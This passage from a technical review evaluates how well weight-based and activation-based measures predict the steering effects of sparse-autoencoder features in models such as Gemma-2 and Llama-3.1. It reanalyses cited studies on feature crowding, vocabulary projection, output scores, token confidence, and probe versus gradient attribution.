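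The comparison between dictionary sizes fits this reading better. Average density at layer 20 of the 2B model was two thirds higher in the wider dictionary, so features there should have needed less steering if closeness itself made them easier to steer. But the amount of steering needed had a median of 3.0 and a mean of 3.39 in both dictionaries, and almost the same number of features failed to respond. Khan and colleagues conclude that relative crowding matters, not absolute similarity. This is consistent with crowding being a marker of sensitive regions, since a sensitive region can remain the most crowded one as the whole dictionary grows. However, the two samples contain different features, and the coarse grid could hide a small difference.

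The team found direct support for recruitment by measuring how closely each feature's 50 neighbours align with a "refusal direction". The average cosine was 0.129 for features that were easy to steer and 0.038 for hard ones. Across 73 features, those with more closely aligned neighbours tended to need less steering (correlation −0.450).

However, the refusal direction was the average of the selected features' own decoder vectors. Even if 75 unit vectors are at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of 1/√75, or 0.115, with their average. With 100 vectors, the figure is 0.10. A neighbour that is one of the selected features therefore gets a score close to 0.129 even if it has nothing to do with refusal. The average also points towards wherever the selected vectors cluster, so features in the cluster will have neighbours that align well with the average, which means the test partly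 measures crowding again.

A direction calculated without the SAE would avoid this circularity. One option is the average difference between the model's activations on requests it refuses and requests it answers. Another check would be to steer the neighbours one at a time. If they share the target behaviour, as the recruitment argument assumes, most neighbours of an easily steered feature should increase refusals on their own.

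### Similar vectors, different effects

The recruitment argument also assumes that nearby decoder vectors have similar effects. Suvorikova and colleagues show when this holds to first order. They define the causal similarity of two features by ablating each one, recording how the output changes, and calculating the cosine similarity of the changes across many inputs. If the Jacobian J is the same for every input and the edits are small, then

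causal similarity = co-activation × cosine(J·d_1, J·d_2)

The causal similarity of two features is their co-activation multiplied by the cosine between their decoder vectors after the model has transformed them into output changes. Co-activation is 1 if the two activations are always proportional and 0 if the features are never active together. For example, a co-activation of 0.3 and a transformed cosine of 0.9 give a causal similarity of 0.27. The formula doesn't include the cosine between the original decoder vectors.

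Co-activation matters here only because causal similarity is defined using ablation. For steering with a fixed coefficient, the same first-order reasoning leaves only the second factor. For example, two features with identical decoder vectors that are never active on the same input have zero causal similarity under ablation, but steering either one has the same effect.

Nearly parallel vectors can even have opposite effects. Take two directions u and v at right angles, and suppose the output doesn't respond to u. Let one decoder vector be proportional to u + 0.1v and the other to u − 0.1v. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but steering with the first moves the output along J·v, and the second moves it the opposite way. Both effects are about a tenth as large as the effect of steering with v.

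If a dictionary had many features around u, those features would have high density and need a lot of steering. Crowding would then correlate positively with the amount of steering needed, as it does in the full Qwen sample, but nobody has shown that this explains the correlation there. The result of Suvorikova and colleagues is mathematical, and their experiments compare activation patterns across separately trained SAEs, not the effects of interventions. Their result does show that crowding can predict the amount of steering needed only if the model responds strongly to what the neighbouring vectors have in common.

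### Adding the neighbours deliberately

Neighbours can also help researchers build a steering vector out of many features. Researchers often score each feature by a statistic, such as the difference in its average activation between desired and undesired answers, and combine the top k. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, argue that this misses useful features because SAEs often split one concept across several features, only some of which get high scores.

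Their method starts from the top 2k features and goes down the ranking, selecting main features along with each one's closest neighbours by cosine similarity, until it has k features in total. It then multiplies each neighbour's coefficient by its similarity to the closest main feature, so a neighbour with a similarity of 0.3 gets 30% of its usual strength.

Liu and colleagues added this step to four scoring methods and tested it on three tasks: following the context when it conflicts with what the model learned in training, writing with positive sentiment, and avoiding toxic text. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points (1.4 on average). Seventeen of these gains reached p < 0.1 over five random seeds. On Gemma-3-12B, the success rate rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. The team tuned the number of neighbours for each task on validation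 data, which gave their method one more adjustable setting than the originals.

They also replaced the neighbours with random features from the same pool. The table averages their results for the four scoring methods on the toxicity task in Gemma-2-2B.

| Features in the steering vector | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Main features only | 65.7% |
| Main features plus random ones | 66.4% |
| Original top k | 68.6% |
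| Main features plus neighbours | 69.9% |

Neighbours helped more than random features did, but the gain over the original top k was only 1.3 points. The original methods also scored 0.9 to 6.4 points lower here than in the main results for the same task and model, a gap that Liu and colleagues don't explain.

The experiment doesn't show that crowded features are easier to steer, because the team never steered single features. They measured each feature's cosine with the direction of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, and inferred from it that similar features have similar steering power. That direction is a poor guide to steering power in Gemma-2-2B, where steering with it raised the success rate by only about one point on two of the three tasks.

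Cosine similarity isn't a reliable guide to meaning either. In the team's examples, a feature for strong frustration or anger has a similarity of 0.20 to one for profanity, while a feature for differing perspectives in relationships has 0.44 to one for technical errors in programming.

Part of the neighbours' advantage may come from a larger displacement, because vectors that point in similar directions have a longer sum than vectors at right angles. Three unit vectors at right angles have a sum of length 1.73, while the three Qwen features in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* have a sum of length 1.91. For six unit vectors with a cosine of 0.25 between each pair, the length is 3.67 instead of 2.45, so the displacement is 50% larger at the same coefficient.

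Liu and colleagues weight neighbours by similarity, which shrinks the neighbours' contribution and limits how much they lengthen the steering vector. If the researchers applied the same weights to the random features, those features would have contributed almost nothing, which would explain why adding them helped so little. Liu and colleagues don't report the lengths of their steering vectors. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length before steering would show whether the neighbours improve the steering direction or only make the push stronger.

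## Do the output tokens a feature points to predict its effect?

The output tokens predict the effect of some features. Every decoder vector points to some output tokens more than others, and the weights alone show which ones. In Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, these tokens are clearly related for roughly a fifth to a quarter of features, and removing such a feature usually changes the logit of its top token a lot. For many other features, the tokens predict the effect poorly because later layers change it. Some researchers therefore add one steered forward pass per feature. This helps them choose features for steering, but it requires a small experiment on each feature, so the method no longer relies on the weights alone.

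### From a decoder vector to a list of tokens

The output matrix W_U contains one vector per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. Vocabulary projection puts the decoder vector d in place of the stream:

s = W_U·d

The result s has one score per token. Its length is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The table shows the scores for three decoder vectors of length 1, in an example where the stream has three coordinates and the vocabulary has three tokens.

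| Token | Its vector in W_U | Score for d = (1, 0, 0) | Score for d = (0, 1, 0) | Score for d = (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice | (3, 0.1, 2) | 3 | 0.1 | 2 |
| snow | (2, −0.1, 2) | 2 | −0.1 | 2 |
| car | (−1, 0.1, 2) | −1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Length of the projection | | 3.74 | 0.17 | 3.46 |

If all three tokens start with a probability of one third, adding (1, 0, 0) just before the output matrix raises "ice" to 72% and lowers "car" to 1%. Adding (0, 1, 0) leaves every token between 29% and 36%. The two vectors have the same decoder norm, but their projections differ in length by a factor of 22.

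The vector (0, 0, 1) also has a long projection, but it raises every logit by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Noël's proxy avoids this problem by measuring the spread of the scores around their average. Duan uses the projection's length, mainly to predict how many other features steering disturbs.

Most researchers look at the top of the list instead. For one feature of Gemma-2-9B, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* lists "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among the ten highest-scoring tokens. This use of the projection is often called the logit lens.

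### What the projection leaves out

The model normalises the residual stream before applying the output matrix. Arad and colleagues and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* apply this normalisation to the decoder vector alone. This brings all decoder vectors to the same scale, so the length of a vector's projection contains no information about the vector's original norm.

In the running model, the normalisation acts on the whole stream h, and the feature is only a small part of it. For a small push δ, the change in the normalised stream is roughly

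(δ − the part of δ parallel to h) / ‖h‖

up to a constant and some learned weights. A push in the direction of the stream therefore has almost no direct effect, however long its projection. If h is (10, 0), adding (1, 0) gives (11, 0), which has the same direction as before. Adding (0, 1) does change the direction, though only by about 6 degrees.

More importantly, the projection covers only the direct path to the logits and omits the later layers, which a gradient includes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* points out that the decoder vector determines the immediate change to the residual stream but not how that change passes through the remaining layers. The paper also finds that few features in its Gemma-2-2B dictionaries shift the logits in a consistent direction, whereas the projection is the same in every context.

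Noël's proxy did better at the two shallower layers tested than at the two deeper ones, although one would expect the projection to work better at deeper layers, where less computation remains.

The projection also misses effects on attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* multiplied decoder vectors by the next layer's attention matrices to find features that should strongly affect which earlier tokens the model attends to. Ablating these features changed the relevant attention scores more than ablating comparison features did, with a median ratio of 43 to 2,161 for features that direct a token's own attention and 9 to 37 for features that attract attention from later tokens. In the Gemma-2 models, features with clear output tokens scored lower on attention at most layers, so a search based on output tokens would miss many of the features most involved in attention.

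### Do clear tokens mean a large effect?

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* calls a feature semantic if its projection passes three tests. Its ten highest-scoring tokens must be spelled similarly and have similar embeddings, and its scores must be concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares depend heavily on the thresholds. In Gemma-2-9B, 50.5% of features passed with lenient thresholds and 10.0% with strict ones. A language model also judged whether the top five tokens expressed a single meaning. Its judgments mostly matched the tests, but it was given only the tokens, not the feature's effect.

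To measure the effect, the study drew 100 semantic features from each of 16 layers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, it used the prompt where that feature is most active. It then chose a comparison feature that failed all three tests, was active at the same position, and had a decoder norm within 5% of the semantic feature's. It ablated each feature in the pair and recorded the logit of the semantic feature's top token. In each layer, 51 to 99 of the 100 semantic features had a suitable match. The table shows medians for six of the layers.

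| Model and layer | Logit change, semantic | Logit change, matched | KL divergence, semantic | KL divergence, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.0001 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.023 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 0.378 | 0.0005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 0.068 | 0.0035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 24 | 3.74 | 0.10 | 0.192 | 0.0048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 0.123 | 0.0017 |

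Across the 16 layers, the median logit change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and from about 0.02 to 0.12 for their partners. If the other logits stay the same, a change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 multiplies or divides them by more than 1,000. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

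The choice of token favours the semantic features, because a partner that strongly promotes some other word would have little effect on this token and would look weak. Measuring the effect on each feature's own top token would be fairer. The KL divergence doesn't depend on a chosen token, and by that measure the semantic features' effects are still about 20 to 770 times larger.

But the study didn't match the pairs on activation, and therefore not on displacement. Each pair is tested on the prompt where the semantic feature is most active, while its partner only has to be active there. In Gemma-2-9B, all decoder vectors have length 1, so matching on norm does nothing. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of displacement. If the model were equally sensitive to both features, the semantic one would need a displacement about 4 to 28 times as large to produce these gaps. A factor of 4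 seems plausible for a feature at its peak, but 28 would be surprising. Activation may therefore explain much of the gap in some Llama layers, but probably not all of it in the deepest Gemma layers. Dividing each effect by its displacement would test this.

The experiment also compares extremes, because it omits features that passed one or two of the tests. It shows that a feature with a clear list of tokens is likely to affect the first token on the list when strongly active, but not how well the projection ranks ordinary features by effect size. Noël's correlations are better evidence on that question, and they suggest that the projection predicts effect size only weakly.

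### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues use two scores to separate features that activate on certain tokens from features that make the model output them. Both scores start from the 20 tokens ranked highest in the feature's vocabulary projection.

For the input score, the team collects between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and notes the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are also in the feature's list:

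input score = (peak tokens that are in the list) / (all peak tokens)

The feature for the word "primary", which failed to steer the model at low and medium strength, has a score of 0.82, meaning that 82% of the peak tokens are in the list. Computing input scores for all features takes one forward pass per text and no intervention.

The output score requires steering. The model reads "In my experience," and the team adds ten times the largest feature activation on that prompt to the chosen feature's activation. They then find the token from the list that the model ranks highest. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

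P = (1 − r/V)·p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Suppose V is 100,000. Without steering, the best token from the list has rank 1,000 and probability 0.0001, so P is about 0.0001. With steering, it has rank 1 and probability 0.4, so P and the output score are both about 0.4.

The rank term hardly matters. A token with rank r can't have a probability above 1/r, so the term lowers P by at most 1/V, or 0.00001 in this example. The output score is therefore almost exactly the rise in probability of the most likely token on the list. That probability is usually close to zero before steering on a neutral prompt, so the team needs only one steered pass per feature.

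A low output score, such as the "primary" feature's 0.000005, can mean that the feature does little or that it promotes tokens outside its list. A feature for "hair" at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. At a suitable strength, it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

In random samples of 100 features per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between.

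A few features score high on both. One at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses", which is further down the list. The model seems to continue as if "contact" were the previous word. Arad and colleagues found that, for features with high input scores, the top token on the list and the generated tokens tended to be words that often occur together. The top token may therefore describe the word before the one the model will generate.

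### Does filtering by output score improve steering?

Arad and colleagues steered with each sampled feature on 50 prompts, generated up to 20 tokens for each, and counted how many came from the feature's list. They chose the steering strength that best balanced this count against the text's fluency, and excluded strengths that produced more than three listed tokens on average.

| Features included | Listed tokens per text |
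|---|---|
| All layers, no filter | 0.5–0.6 |
| Later layers only, no filter | About 0.8 |
| All layers, output score of at least 0.9 | 1.1–1.4 |

Removing random features made no significant difference. A threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4, so discarding features that barely affect their listed tokens accounts for much of the improvement. Restricting the sample to later layers also helps and requires no steered passes. But filtering by output score still helps within those layers, where it raised the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

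This test is partly circular because it counts successes using the same 20 tokens as the output score. It shows that a single steered token on one prompt predicts what happens over 20 tokens on other prompts, but it doesn't show that the text expresses the intended concept.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Arad and colleagues used the benchmark's features for 1,000 concepts in instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

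| Layer | SAE steering, published AxBench result | SAE steering, Arad and colleagues, no filter | SAE steering, output score of at least 0.1 | Prompting, published AxBench result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 1.075 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing their filtered features with the published SAE results. The improvement over their own unfiltered run is a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gap existed before filtering, and they suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain it.

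The filtered score also averages over only the concepts whose features passed, while the prompting score averages over all of them. The filter helps a researcher looking for any feature that steers well, but it may remove the feature for a particular concept that another researcher needs.

### Does an interpretable dictionary steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs whose features are easier to describe are also better for steering, comparing whole dictionaries rather than individual features. They trained 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

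To score a feature's interpretability, a language model reads 15 passages that mark where the feature is active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Ten of the 14 are random passages, in which most features are inactive, so a model that always predicted "inactive" would score about 71%. The team averaged this score over 100 features per SAE and used the AxBench ratings to measure steering on the same features.

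They compared the two averages using Kendall's τ, which is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token (τ = 0.54). With about 520 and 820 active features, τ was −0.22 and −0.05. These figures are imprecise because there are only 15 SAEs at each sparsity level.

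Each data point here is a whole SAE, so the result helps someone choose between SAEs but doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE are better for steering. A weak relationship would not be surprising either across SAEs or within one, because the interpretability score is based on when a feature is active, and the features that recognise a token are often not the ones that make the model write it.

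### Selecting features by the change in confidence

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to select features without using the vocabulary projection. They steer with a feature for one forward pass and measure how much the model's confidence in its next token changes. With p₁, p₂, ... as the probabilities of the k most likely tokens, they define

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log p_k)/k

Lower values of C mean higher confidence. The team uses k = 1, so C depends only on the probability of the most likely token. The feature's score is C with steering minus C without it. If steering raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.6, C falls from 1.61 to 0.51 and the score is −1.10.

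This score can detect an effect on tokens that the projection misses, but it doesn't identify those tokens. A feature that replaces a top token of probability 0.2 with a different token of the same probability scores zero, even though the model's answer has changed. A feature that makes the model repeat an irrelevant word with high confidence gets a large score.

The preprint *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports using the prompt "From my experience," and multiplying the feature's activation by 10. This would leave a feature that is inactive on the prompt at zero, so the actual procedure may differ from the description.

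Output score and token confidence both require an intervention, unlike the other measures in the table.

| Measure | Intervention? | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | No | None |
| Input score | No | One pass per text, shared by all features |
| Interpretability score | No | One pass per text, shared by all features, plus two calls to a judge model per feature |
| Output score | Yes | One steered pass per feature |
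| Token confidence | Yes | One steered pass per feature, plus one shared unsteered pass |

These small experiments take far less compute than the steering evaluation they are meant to predict. Scoring 100 features by token confidence takes 101 passes over a few words. Wang and colleagues' full steering evaluation of the same 100 features took 15 to 23 hours on two GPUs, depending on the model, and cost about $5 in judge fees.

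### What the 52.52% measures

Wang and colleagues report that selecting features by token confidence improves steering by 52.52% over selecting them by output score. This figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Averaged over the three models, selecting by output score raised the steering score by 75.1%, and selecting by token confidence raised it by 127.6%. Comparing the two methods directly gives smaller gains for token confidence.

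| Model | No selection | Output score | Token confidence | Gain of token confidence over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

The three direct gains average about 30%. Token confidence did better than output score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design. The largest exception was the gated SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, where output score reached 0.389 and token confidence 0.143.

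The selection procedure may also inflate the gains. For each SAE, the team ranked features by how much steering raised or lowered confidence. They then formed several subsets from each end of the ranking, some with only one feature, measured how well each subset steered, and kept the best. Even a useless ranking could score well this way. Suppose 10 of an SAE's 100 features have a steering score of 1.33 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.133. If we rank the features at random, form subsets of the first one to five features from each end, and keep the best subset, its expected score is above 0.45.

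The team selected the same number of features with both methods. But if they didn't also choose among several subsets for output score, the comparison favours token confidence. Choosing the subset on some prompts and measuring its steering score on others would reduce the bias.

### Why the correlation with interpretability vanished

Wang and colleagues compared interpretability with steering again after selecting features by token confidence. Kendall's τ fell from 0.298 to 0.082 (p = 0.26), so the remaining correlation could easily be due to chance. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant, and possibly harmful, for the features that steer most effectively.

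The comparison doesn't test that claim, because the steering score now covers the selected features while the interpretability score is still the average for the whole SAE. If that average is 0.8, the selected features might score 0.95 or 0.6, but the analysis would use 0.8 in either case.

Noise could also have weakened the correlation. The steering score was averaged over 100 features before selection but may be averaged over only a few afterwards, which would make it less reliable. Keeping the best of several subsets adds more chance variation. The preprint's separate analysis found a τ of −0.069 between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, which was also indistinguishable from zero. Testing whether interpretability predicts steering among effective features would require correlating the two scores feature by feature within the selected group.

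## Can activation statistics predict effects, or is a gradient needed?

Activation statistics show when a feature is active and what the model tends to output at those times. They don't determine the effect of changing the feature, and Guo and colleagues found that they predicted this effect poorly in four language models. The gradient predicted it almost exactly for very small steering steps and usually gave the right sign for ablations, but it became unreliable when steering went well beyond a feature's natural range.

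### Why observation isn't enough

Guo and colleagues give an example in which an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, such as (1, 1) on one prompt and (2, 2) on another. The output equals the second coordinate. A linear probe that regresses the output on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to that coordinate will raise the output by 1. But adding 1 turns (2, 2) into (3, 2) and leaves the output at 2, so the true effect is 0.

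More prompts of this kind wouldn't help, because the coordinates x₁ and x₂ are equal in all of them. The formulas x₂, x₁ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ therefore fit every observation equally well, but adding 1 to x₁ alone changes them by 0, 1 and 10 respectively.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. The differences between activations in the data span a set of directions, which in the example is just the diagonal. If the average edit has any component outside this span, the data are compatible with any effect. The proof adds a term to the true output function that is zero on every observed activation but has a constant slope in an unobserved direction. Correlations, differences in means, rank tests and probe coefficients are the same with or without this term, so none of them can determine the size or even the sign of the effect. Assuming that the model's slopes change slowly doesn't rule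 out this term, because its slope is constant.

The theorem is about what one can learn from recorded activations and outputs alone. A trained model has only one output function, and anyone with the weights can compute its slope in any direction. The theorem also does not apply if the activations vary in every direction, as they might over enough text.

Activation statistics did not predict effects in the experiments. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a prompt length. The largest group had eleven prompts, so the differences covered at most ten directions, while each token's activation has between 768 and 4,096 coordinates. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the observed directions. Almost any edit would lie mostly outside so few directions, so this reflects the small groups more than anything special about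 the features. Pooling the groups would cover more directions, but typically 63% to 82% of a pooled probe's coefficient came from differences between groups, so the probe mostly compared different answers and prompt lengths.

### What the gradient adds

Attribution, the product of gradient and edit, uses the slope directly. Guo and colleagues average it over prompts:

attribution = average of (gradient · edit)

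In the example, the gradient is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so the attribution is 0, which is correct. But attribution can be wrong if the gradient changes over the course of the edit. The table adds two more examples that Guo and colleagues use to explain why probe and attribution differ. The last column follows from putting the edited activations into the output formula.

| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual average effect |
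|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal coordinates | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to zero | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the second row, the probe fits a line through the only two points in the data and misses the steep slope at both. In the third row, the probe is exactly right and attribution gives twice the true effect, because the slope is 1 at x = 2 but averages 0.5 between x = 0 and x = 2. A gradient is therefore not always better than a probe for a large edit.

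For ablation, the gradient and the activation have to be multiplied on each prompt before averaging. Suppose a feature is inactive on nine prompts, where the slope of the output along its decoder vector is 1, and has an activation of 10 on a tenth prompt, where the slope is −1. Its average activation is 1 and the average slope is 0.8, so multiplying the averages predicts that ablation will lower the output by 0.8 on average. But ablation does nothing on the first nine prompts and raises the output by about 10 on the tenth, so the average effect is an increase of about 1.

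This happens often in real models because most features are active on few tokens. Guo and colleagues split each ablation's attribution into the product of average activation and average slope, and a correction for how the two vary together. Depending on the model, the correction was the larger part for 17% to 52% of the selected features and reversed the predicted sign for 4% to 26%. Predicting an effect from a feature's average activation and the model's average sensitivity to it may therefore get the direction wrong.

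### Testing the predictions in four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their 8,818 prompts cover eleven tasks, including capital cities, antonyms and simple addition. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and the other 1,755 to test them. The output is the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task.

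They selected features in two ways. FDFI, the statistical method behind the "Turkish" example, gave 756 testable combinations of feature and task, only 23 of them from Llama. Taking the ten features with the largest probe coefficients for each task gave 380 combinations.

The probe greatly overestimated the effect of steering. For the FDFI features, the median ratio of attribution to probe coefficient was 2.8% to 4.6%, depending on the model. Noise could lower this ratio by inflating the coefficient, so Guo and colleagues simulated the effect of noise alone. The simulations gave a median ratio between 6.7% and 22.6%, and in every model all 20,000 simulated medians were above the observed one.

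The evidence that probes get the sign wrong is weaker. Probe and attribution had opposite signs for 22% to 36% of the FDFI combinations, but noise alone would have produced even more disagreement. In a more reliable comparison, limited to the 141 combinations where both quantities were clearly different from zero, the signs were opposite in 27 (19%).

Guo and colleagues then steered the 380 combinations with large probe coefficients by a very small amount, which typically changed the answer's probability by less than a thousandth of its value. The measured response was typically between 1.000 and 1.001 times the attribution, while the probe coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the response. The near-perfect match between response and attribution mainly confirms that they computed the gradients correctly, since a gradient is by definition the limit of such small steps.

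Larger steps are a harder test, so the next table gives results for displacements of one and five times a feature's maximum activation, with ranges across the four models. The last column is the share of combinations where the measured response per unit of displacement differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size.

| Displacement | Features selected by | First answer token changed | Attribution off by more than half |
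|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × maximum activation | FDFI | 5–22% | 4–24% |
| 1 × maximum activation | Probe coefficient | 2–7% | 7–15% |
| 5 × maximum activation | FDFI | 30–68% | 65–74% |
| 5 × maximum activation | Probe coefficient | 15–34% | 39–60% |

At five times the maximum, the approximation failed for most FDFI features in every model, but the same was not true of coefficient-selected features. Attribution was still closer than the probe to the measured response in at least 95% of cases, but the probe was easy to beat because its predictions were usually far too large.

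The test may also make the gradient look more accurate than it would in ordinary steering. Guo and colleagues pushed each feature in both directions and divided the difference between the two results by the distance between the two pushes. This cancels some of the curvature that affects a push in one direction. For example, if the output is x + x², the slope at zero is 1. Pushes of +2 and −2 change the output by 6 and 2, and (6 − 2)/4 is 1, which matches the slope. But the +2 push alone changes the output by 6, three times the 2 predicted from the slope.

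Ablation is a better test in this respect because it makes one realistic edit in one direction. Guo and colleagues ablated each selected feature at every token except the first and compared the result with the prediction for the same prompt.

| Model | Prompt and feature pairs | Sign right, gradient | Sign right, probe | Correlation with effect, gradient | Correlation with effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
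| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe scores below chance on sign partly because of how it is scored. It reads only the last token, so it predicts no change when the feature is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. They also tried probes that average over all the tokens in the prompt. These almost never predicted no change, but the attribution was typically only 6% to 30% of the change these probes predicted, and the signs were opposite in 16% to 54% of cases. These figures compare the averaged probes with attribution, not with the measured effects of ablation.

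The gradient's correlations of about 0.6 in the Gemma models are much weaker than its sign agreement would suggest. It predicted whether an ablation would make the right answer more or less likely, but it predicted the size of the change less accurately.

### Which features would each method choose?

Guo and colleagues also tested how often each method's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest response per unit of displacement. They used 28 combinations of model and task, each with at least two FDFI features. Random choice would be right in about 3.3 of the 28 cases.

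| Displacement | FDFI | Probe coefficient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| 10 standard deviations | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 × maximum activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 × maximum activation | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 × maximum activation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The two activation-based methods did no better than chance at any displacement. Attribution was perfect at the smallest displacement but barely better than chance at five times the maximum activation. Guo and colleagues computed attribution and measured steering on the same prompts, and they designed the comparison after seeing their main results.

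In a second comparison, each method chose up to ten features per task, and the team ablated each method's features together on prompts not used to compute the attributions. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger effects than those chosen by differences in average activation in 24 of the 28.

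FDFI did better here. Attribution beat it in 23 of 28 combinations, but the average advantage was 0.49 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 1.44. In Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets had the larger average effect. So a method based only on activations can find sets of features that matter, even if it can't identify which feature in the set has the largest effect.

The design also favours attribution for a reason that has little to do with the strength of single features. The other methods score features one at a time and ignore whether their effects point the same way, while the attribution method picks the set with the largest predicted total effect. Two features that change the output by +1 and −1 would cancel when ablated together, and only the attribution method avoids such pairs. Comparing the average size of the single-feature effects in each set would remove this advantage.

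### Are the most selective features the strongest?

Researchers often look for features that are active for one concept and almost inactive otherwise. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tests whether such selective features have large effects. The study uses GPT-2-small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Munigety trained a small SAE on these sentences and selected ten features that each respond to a particular name when it is the answer.

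Selectivity is a feature's average activation when its name is the right answer, divided by its average activation when that name is the wrong answer. The effect is how much ablating the feature reduces the gap between the right and wrong names' logits. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. The feature for "Sid" had a selectivity of 321 and an effect of 0.34 logits, while the one for "Jane" had a selectivity of 19 and an effect of 1.16 logits.

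With only ten features, the 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to +0.11, so the true correlation could be zero. The two or three most extreme ratios also strongly influence the estimate. Using ranks instead of raw values weakens the correlation to −0.41. Ratios this large depend mainly on how close the denominator is to zero, so a tiny difference in a feature that barely activates can double them.

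The effects may not be stable enough for this comparison. In the baseline of a later experiment in the same paper, ablating the "Sid" feature had an effect of 0.85 logits instead of 0.34, and ablating "Adam", another highly selective feature, had an effect of 0.78 instead of 0.52. With these values, the most selective features would no longer look especially weak. The data don't support ranking features by selectivity, but they also don't show that selective features have smaller effects.

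That experiment also showed that a feature's effect can change while its activation stays almost the same. Munigety reworded the sentences, for instance replacing "gave" with "handed". The ten features were still strongly active, with averages of 27 to 44 compared with 28 to 52 before, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. This drop would have been hard to predict from activation statistics alone. A gradient computed on the new sentences could at least reflect a change in the model's sensitivity.

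### Features that match but never activate

Another common shortcut is to find the decoder vector closest to a direction known to represent a concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested this in a toy model where the true directions are known. The model compresses 32 input features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The paper trained two TopK SAEs on the model's activations, a good one that keeps 4 features active at a time and a degraded one that keeps 13. It then matched each of the 22 well-represented features to the nearest decoder vector in each SAE.

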